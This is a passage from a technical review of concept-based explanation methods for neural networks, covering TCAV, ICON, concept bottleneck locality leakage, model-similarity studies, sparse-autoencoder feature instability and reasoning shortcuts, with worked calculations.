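A linear probe scores a concept by how well a linear model predicts it from the layer. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's scores for concepts with zero true importance grew to 8 to 12 times their original size, while ICON's grew to at most 1.2 times. The comparison favours ICON in one respect, because the true importance, like ICON's score, is defined as a share of the layer's variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in scale accounts for part of the error of probes and CAVs.

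In the second experiment, they pasted an artificial microscope lens into a chosen percentage of the melanoma pictures in a skin-lesion dataset and trained a classifier on each version. The more often the lens appeared in melanoma pictures during training, the more accuracy a network lost when the lens was absent, up to 7.0 percentage points. At the output, the lens's share of ICON's total for all named variables rose from about 0 to 43 per cent.

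They also scored the lens in a classifier trained without it, using test pictures in which its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens was below 1 per cent in the last two layers, while the linear probe's score rose with the correlation to as much as 12 per cent. In a similar test with an artificial timestamp, which was absent from every network's training data, ICON's score was again below 1 per cent. TCAV's score ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent with a discriminant CAV. With a mean-difference CAV, it stayed at about 9 per cent, above the 5.6 per cent that each of the 18 variables would receive in an equal division (own calculation). The mean-difference CAV's invariance under linear maps therefore does not prevent false positives.

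Rane and colleagues take zero as the correct score in these tests because the artefacts were absent from training. But a network trained without the lens may still respond to its dark rim. Pasting the lens into pictures and recording how that network's output changes would show whether it does.

ICON's rule for shared variance can also hide a concept that the network uses. Suppose the output is c₁ + 0.9c₂, where the two concepts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95. If we leave the outcome label aside, c₁ comes first and gets 97.8 per cent of the variance, while c₂ gets 2.2 per cent (own calculation). The score for c₂ isn't zero, so sensitivity (a) formally holds, but a reader would conclude that c₂ hardly matters.

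Whether ICON is implementation invariant depends on the layer. ICON standardises every unit, so rescaling units does not affect it, but adding a unit that has no effect on later layers changes a hidden layer's total variance and therefore the shares. Functionally equivalent networks give the same output for every picture, so ICON satisfies strict implementation invariance at the output (own derivation).

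### Bottleneck models and irrelevant pixels

A concept bottleneck model's prediction depends only on its concept units, which appears to avoid these difficulties, but the explanation can still mislead if a unit responds to something other than the concept it is named after. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by changing parts of the picture. They define a concept's local region as a minimal set of pixels that suffices to determine the concept, such as the tail for "tail colour". Changes outside the region should not change the concept's value, which is sensitivity (b) applied to pixels, and hiding the region should change it, which is a version of sensitivity (a).

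Their strictest measure, *locality leakage*, searches for the worst possible change outside the region:

leakage = average over concepts j of max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|,

where gⱼ is the predicted value of concept j, between 0 and 1, and x′ is any input that agrees with x inside the region of j. Two gentler measures black out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept and record how far the prediction moves.

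The first experiment used synthetic pictures with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so the shape at one position does not help a network predict the shape at another. All the networks reached perfect accuracy, yet leakage was at least 0.4 and exceeded 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Keeping the number of parameters or the receptive field constant did not remove the effect of depth. Weight decay and adversarial training did not bring leakage below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

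The table also includes results for photographs of birds (the CUB dataset) and everyday scenes (COCO). One variant of the standard model represents each concept by a vector, and the other by a probability distribution over vectors.

| Data and model | Leakage | Change when own region is masked | Change when another region is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, standard bottleneck | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
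| Synthetic, vector variant | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic, probabilistic variant | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds, standard bottleneck | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes, standard bottleneck | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes, probabilistic variant | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the synthetic data, the standard model has the worst leakage but the best separation under masking. The leakage test allows any pixel values, including patterns that no picture would contain. That makes it the right test for an axiom that covers all inputs, which a single counterexample can refute, but masking is closer to what a user would encounter.

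In the bird pictures, hiding the relevant part changed the prediction barely more than hiding an irrelevant one. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour after Raman and colleagues had covered the tail. They attribute this to the model inferring the colour from the body and head, and they prove that correlated concepts make such shortcuts possible. Suppose there are s cues among the other concepts, each present with probability at least β and each predicting the concept with an error of at most α. Then some predictor that uses only those cues has an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and five cues, the bound is about 0.08 (own calculation). The second term is the chance that no cue is present, which assumes that the cues occur independently (own derivation). In practice, networks trained on more combinations of concepts gave steadier predictions for pictures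 that shared a concept but differed in others.

### Different functions and approximate zeros

The two networks in a model contrast score compute different functions, one for orientation and one for colour. Their explanations should therefore differ, and the score, whether good or bad, is not evidence about implementation invariance. A method that gives every concept a score of zero in every network satisfies implementation invariance and sensitivity (b) but fails sensitivity (a). Conversely, a method could rank used and unused concepts correctly in each of these networks and still change its scores when someone rescales a unit.

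Even the violations of sensitivity are less clear-cut than the experiments suggest. Recolouring a bar changed the orientation network's output by 0.0011 on average, so sensitivity (b) strictly doesn't apply to that network. For any picture whose output changes, sensitivity (a) requires a non-neutral score for colour. The fair criticism of TCAV is that it gave the same kind of result for a negligible effect as for a decisive one. Effects of exactly zero may be rare in trained networks. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, ICON attributed 0.4 per cent of the output's variance to the date of the scan, and a separate statistical test by Rane and colleagues found that the prediction depended on the date beyond what age and seven other variables could explain.

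An experimenter can build a network that provably ignores colour, rather than rely on training to produce one (own proposal). The experimenter runs two copies of the orientation network side by side, one on the original picture and one on a version with the red and green channels exchanged, and averages their outputs. Exchanging the channels of the input only swaps the two copies' activations, so the average cannot change. The combined hidden layer still reveals the colour, because it holds the activations for both versions in a known order. If the concept pictures are red bars and the comparison pictures are the same bars in green, the mean-difference CAV gives each picture and its recoloured version equal and opposite sensitivities. The TCAV score is then exactly 0.5 on a class that contains both versions of every picture, provided no sensitivity is zero. With unmatched concept pictures,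 the score may differ from 0.5, and the error would lie in the CAV, since the network ignores colour.

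## Comparisons of separately trained models

People often compare concept explanations across repeated training runs of one model or across models of different designs. Such models seldom compute the same function, so differences between their explanations need not violate implementation invariance. Two classifiers that each label 90 per cent of a test set correctly may disagree on up to 20 per cent of it (own calculation). These comparisons therefore provide only indirect evidence about the axiom, and the evidence is stronger when the models' outputs agree more closely.

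### Why the hidden layers can differ

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse two-layer linear networks, which compute y = W₂W₁x and have hidden activations W₁x. As with any linear layer, applying an invertible map to the hidden activations leaves the output unchanged if the next layer undoes the map. Braun et al. ask which of the networks that compute the same function have hidden layers that reflect the task.

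Suppose two networks both copy their two inputs to their two outputs. The plain network has hidden units x₁ and x₂ and passes them on unchanged. The stretched network has hidden units 10x₁ and x₂ and multiplies the first by 0.1 on the way out. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the plain network's hidden activations are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, while the stretched network's are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98 (own calculation). Judged by cosine similarity, the stretched network's hidden layer hardly distinguishes the two inputs, even though both networks produce the same outputs.

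Test accuracy and robustness to noisy inputs depend only on the product W₂W₁, so they are the same for both versions. Noise in the weights affects the two versions differently. If each of the eight weights receives independent noise with a small variance σ², the expected squared error on either input is about 8σ² in the plain network and 204σ² in the stretched one, because the activation of 10 amplifies the noise in the output weights.

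Braun and colleagues prove a general version. The solutions most robust to weight noise minimise ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where the columns of X are the training inputs. These solutions all have the same pairwise similarities between hidden activations. The training data determine these similarities, so Braun and colleagues call the representations task-specific. If solutions only need low error or robustness to input noise, the similarities can take almost any values. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting its performance.

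On the training inputs, the noise-robust solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. A support vector machine's CAV rotates or reflects with the layer, so it gives the same TCAV score in every solution, provided the concept examples are linear combinations of the training inputs (own derivation). Robustness to weight noise would thus remove the dependence on units of measurement that makes discriminant CAVs unreliable.

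The proof does not show that training finds such solutions, although Braun and colleagues consider it compatible with gradient descent favouring them. They also trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered them without changing their outputs by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding units with no outgoing effect. When noise was added to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. If training favours robust weights, separately trained networks should differ less in their coordinates than is algebraically possible.

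### From equal outputs to nearly equal outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study classifiers and language models that score each output by the dot product of the last hidden layer and a vector for that output. They restate a known theorem that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors vary in every dimension of the layer, an invertible linear map turns one hidden layer into the other. The condition on the vectors requires more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2, a language model with about 50,000 tokens, meets it easily, but a standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet cannot, because it has 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions (own calculation).

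Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can give nearly equal probabilities even when no linear map relates their hidden layers. They measure the difference between the probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical, and construct such pairs of models with arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose one model gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.98 for cat, 0.015 for dog and 0.005 for lorry, and another model swaps the last two. The divergence is only 0.011 (own calculation), but the models rank dog and lorry in opposite orders, and the layout of their hidden layers can reflect this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Nielsen and colleagues also found trained classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different hidden layers.

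At the last hidden layer, a mean-difference CAV avoids this problem when the outputs match exactly, even if the vectors do not span the layer. The class score is an affine function of the activations there, so the product of its gradient and the mean difference equals

average class score of the concept examples − average class score of the comparison examples.

This quantity depends only on outputs, so mean-difference TCAV at the last hidden layer satisfies strict implementation invariance among networks with an affine final layer and equal class scores (own derivation). If two trained models get different TCAV scores this way, they must also give different class scores to some of the example photographs. However, a user could get the same result without TCAV by running the photographs through the network and comparing the average outputs.

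### Which concepts two models share

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compare image classifiers by testing whether one model's activations can predict another model's concepts. For each class, they pass the same image patches through both models and decompose each model's activations into ten concepts, each with a strength for every patch. They then fit a sparse linear regression from the second model's activations to the strengths of the first model's concepts. The correlation between predicted and actual strengths measures how well the second model represents each concept. A version of integrated gradients measures how much each concept contributes to the first model's output.

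They compared four pairs of models at the penultimate layer. Two pairs had roughly equal overall accuracy. One was ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and the other was two larger vision transformers, one pretrained with DINO and the other with MAE. They did not report how often the models in a pair chose the same label. In all four pairs, most concepts had a similarity above about 0.6. But every pair except DINO and MAE had several concepts that mattered to one model and that the other represented less well. For example, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. When they predicted this concept from ViT-S's activations, the predictions were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people. Equal accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether two models share their important concepts.

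Kondapaneni and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by replacing a concept's actual strengths in one model with those predicted from the other, then recomputing the first model's output. For important concepts, poorer predictions changed the output more, while replacing the strengths of unimportant concepts did not change the class scores.

They also checked the method on a controlled difference by training two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs with added pink squares. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the pictures of one species, the common eider. In the second's, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it carried no information about species. Both networks reached about 34 per cent accuracy, but the second network's similarity to the first's pink-square concept was almost zero. As with the model contrast score,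 this result is not evidence against implementation invariance, because the two networks compute different functions.

In less controlled comparisons, low similarity may be an artefact of the regression. A concept represented by a unit with small activations needs a large weight, which the lasso penalises more (own derivation). Two functionally equivalent networks could therefore score as less similar than a network compared with itself.

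In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) analyse model stitching, which feeds one network's hidden activations through a trained connecting map into the later layers of another. They prove that two layers contain the same information about a task only if ideal stitching works in both directions. For example, a layer that holds colour and shape can be stitched into a network that needs only shape, but stitching in the other direction may fail. They also prove that two layers can hold the same information about the labels but different information about the input, because each may discard different irrelevant details. A concept missing from one model may therefore be a detail that was irrelevant to its task.

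A different approach is to search for equally good models that disagree. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a small tolerance of a reference model's. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train several bottleneck models together and penalise similarity between their predicted concept values, so one model may identify a bird by its wing pattern and another by its beak. They argue that changing only the random seed usually produces models with similar representations, so comparing seeds may underestimate how much equally accurate models can differ. Their own models show that such differences are possible, but provide little evidence about what ordinary training produces.

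*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of this set. The paper proposes fixing the list of concepts, the attribution method and the meaning of "absent" before training. This makes explanations of different runs comparable, although the same concept may still receive different scores.

### TCAV on five heartbeat classifiers

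The closest test of TCAV itself under retraining is *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026), a small study in a minor journal. The study trained a convolutional network five times to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 electrocardiogram recordings of about a day each. Only the initial weights and the order of the training batches varied between runs.

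At each of three depths, they tested three concepts: irregular timing between beats, abnormal beats, and distance to a change of rhythm. Each CAV came from logistic regression on up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without. Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV could learn to recognise the condition. To prevent this, they fitted the CAVs only to windows without atrial fibrillation. The table gives the number of models in which each concept had a significant positive or negative association with the prediction.

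| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 5 positive | 2 positive, 2 negative, 1 not significant | 3 positive, 2 not significant |
| Abnormal beats | 5 positive | 3 positive, 2 negative | 4 positive, 1 not significant |
| Distance to rhythm change | 2 positive, 3 negative | 4 negative, 1 not significant | 2 positive, 2 negative, 1 not significant |

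Jennah and colleagues count three results that replicate, four that reverse and two that are inconclusive. However, their rule for replication requires a significant result in all five models, and distance to rhythm change at the middle layer was not significant in the reference model, so the counts should be two, four and three. Of the 67 pairs of significant results for the same concept and layer, 47 (70 per cent) agree in direction, compared with an average of 50 per cent if the signs were random (own calculations).

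The paper gives an area under the ROC curve for only one model (0.976) and does not report how often the five models' outputs agree, so some of the reversals may reflect real differences in function. Others may come from the classifier, since logistic regression can reverse a sensitivity when units differ only in scale. The reversals may also be small. The significance tests compare 200 resampled CAVs in each model with 200 random ones, which makes even a slight shift in the TCAV score detectable. The table of results for the five models lists the directions of the effects but not their sizes.

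Two additions to the experiment would help separate these explanations (own proposal). One is to make the beat intervals in a recording more irregular and run it through all five networks, to see whether their outputs change in the same direction. The other is to repeat the analysis with a mean-difference CAV, which would remove the effect of scale. If the outputs changed in the same direction and the discriminant scores still reversed, the reversal would be much stronger evidence of a failure of invariance.

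### Retraining only the explainer

Work on sparse autoencoders removes the uncertainty about whether outputs match by keeping the explained network fixed. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation from a few features in a large dictionary, which it learns without concept labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained only the autoencoder, using a new random seed but the same language model and data.

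The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the features of two dictionaries were first paired to maximise their average cosine similarity, once using the vectors that detect the features and once using the vectors that rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42 per cent. On Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any other.

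Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its match in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Agreement between dictionaries fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. An older design, which uses a ReLU and penalises the sum of the activations, was more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

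These results do not violate implementation invariance if the axiom assumes a fixed random seed for the explainer, but they show that the network alone does not determine the explanation. Comparisons between two networks' dictionaries therefore need a baseline, which is the overlap between dictionaries trained on the same network with different seeds. Even two functionally equivalent networks could not be expected to share more than this when the explainer's seed also changes.

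Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the causes of the instability. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. On average, about 75 per cent of the features in one dictionary had a counterpart in another. This figure is not comparable with the 42 per cent for Pythia, because the network, layer and dictionary size differ, and the matching used only the vectors that rebuild the activations.

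Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones because they activate less often. The individual unstable features did not recur, but the subspace they occupied largely did. In three dimensions, for example, one dictionary could use the coordinate axes and another could use (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. The vectors within each set are perpendicular and both sets span the same space, but the highest cosine between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is 0.67 (own calculation), so no feature counts as shared. An explanation that scored the whole subspace would be the same for both dictionaries.

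### Right labels through the wrong concepts

Models can also agree on the labels because the task lets them confuse one concept with another. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of such tasks, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Many of the models they tested are neuro-symbolic, meaning that a neural network predicts concepts from a picture and given rules turn those concepts into a label. A reasoning shortcut occurs when wrong concepts still lead to the right label. For example, a driving model may mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop whenever it should.

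The table compares label and concept quality for six of their results, averaged over ten random seeds. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. DeepProbLog is a neuro-symbolic model, and CLIP is a pretrained model of images and text.

| Task | Model | F1 for labels | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding handwritten digits | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 |
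| Adding handwritten digits | Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Simulated driving | Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 |

The scores compare each model with the correct answers, so they do not show how often two runs agree. Bortolotti and colleagues helped the concept bottleneck by labelling the concepts in 100 training examples. They used TCAV to extract concepts from the ordinary network and CLIP, which they say can introduce noise, so the extraction may have caused some of the errors. DeepProbLog's concepts come directly from the model, so its results are the clearest evidence that a model can predict the right labels while using the wrong concepts.

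One of their tasks also yields an exact counterexample to implementation invariance (own derivation). Two pictures each show a handwritten 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is a 1. Let p₁ and p₂ be a model's probabilities that the first and second digits are 1. If the rule treats the digits as independent, the probability of "yes" is

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

Replacing p₁ with 1 − p₁ and p₂ with 1 − p₂ leaves this expression unchanged. A second model that swaps 0 and 1 therefore gives the same output on every possible input, including pictures that show no digit. The two models are functionally equivalent, but if the explanation consists of the named concept values, they get opposite explanations. Training a bottleneck model only on labels provides no information about which assignment of 0 and 1 is intended.

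TCAV would give these two models the same concept sensitivity if a user supplied labelled pictures of 0s and 1s. Exchanging p with 1 − p reflects and shifts the concept layer, and a CAV refitted to the same pictures is reflected with it (own derivation). The names of the bottleneck's units do not change with the layer, because they depend on what the designer intended each unit to mean.

Bortolotti and colleagues also provide a program that counts the possible readings before anyone trains a model. For three binary digits, labelled "yes" if they contain an odd number of 1s, 24 readings give the right label for every combination, including the intended reading. These are the six orders of the digits, each combined with the four ways to invert an even number of them (own calculation). If the training data contain only one combination, the number of readings rises to 192.

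The wrong readings can become harmful when the rules change. In the simulated driving task, Bortolotti and colleagues changed the rules to let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency, and DeepProbLog's F1 score for labels fell from 0.80 to 0.62. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights makes the right decisions under the original rules, but in an emergency it may drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.
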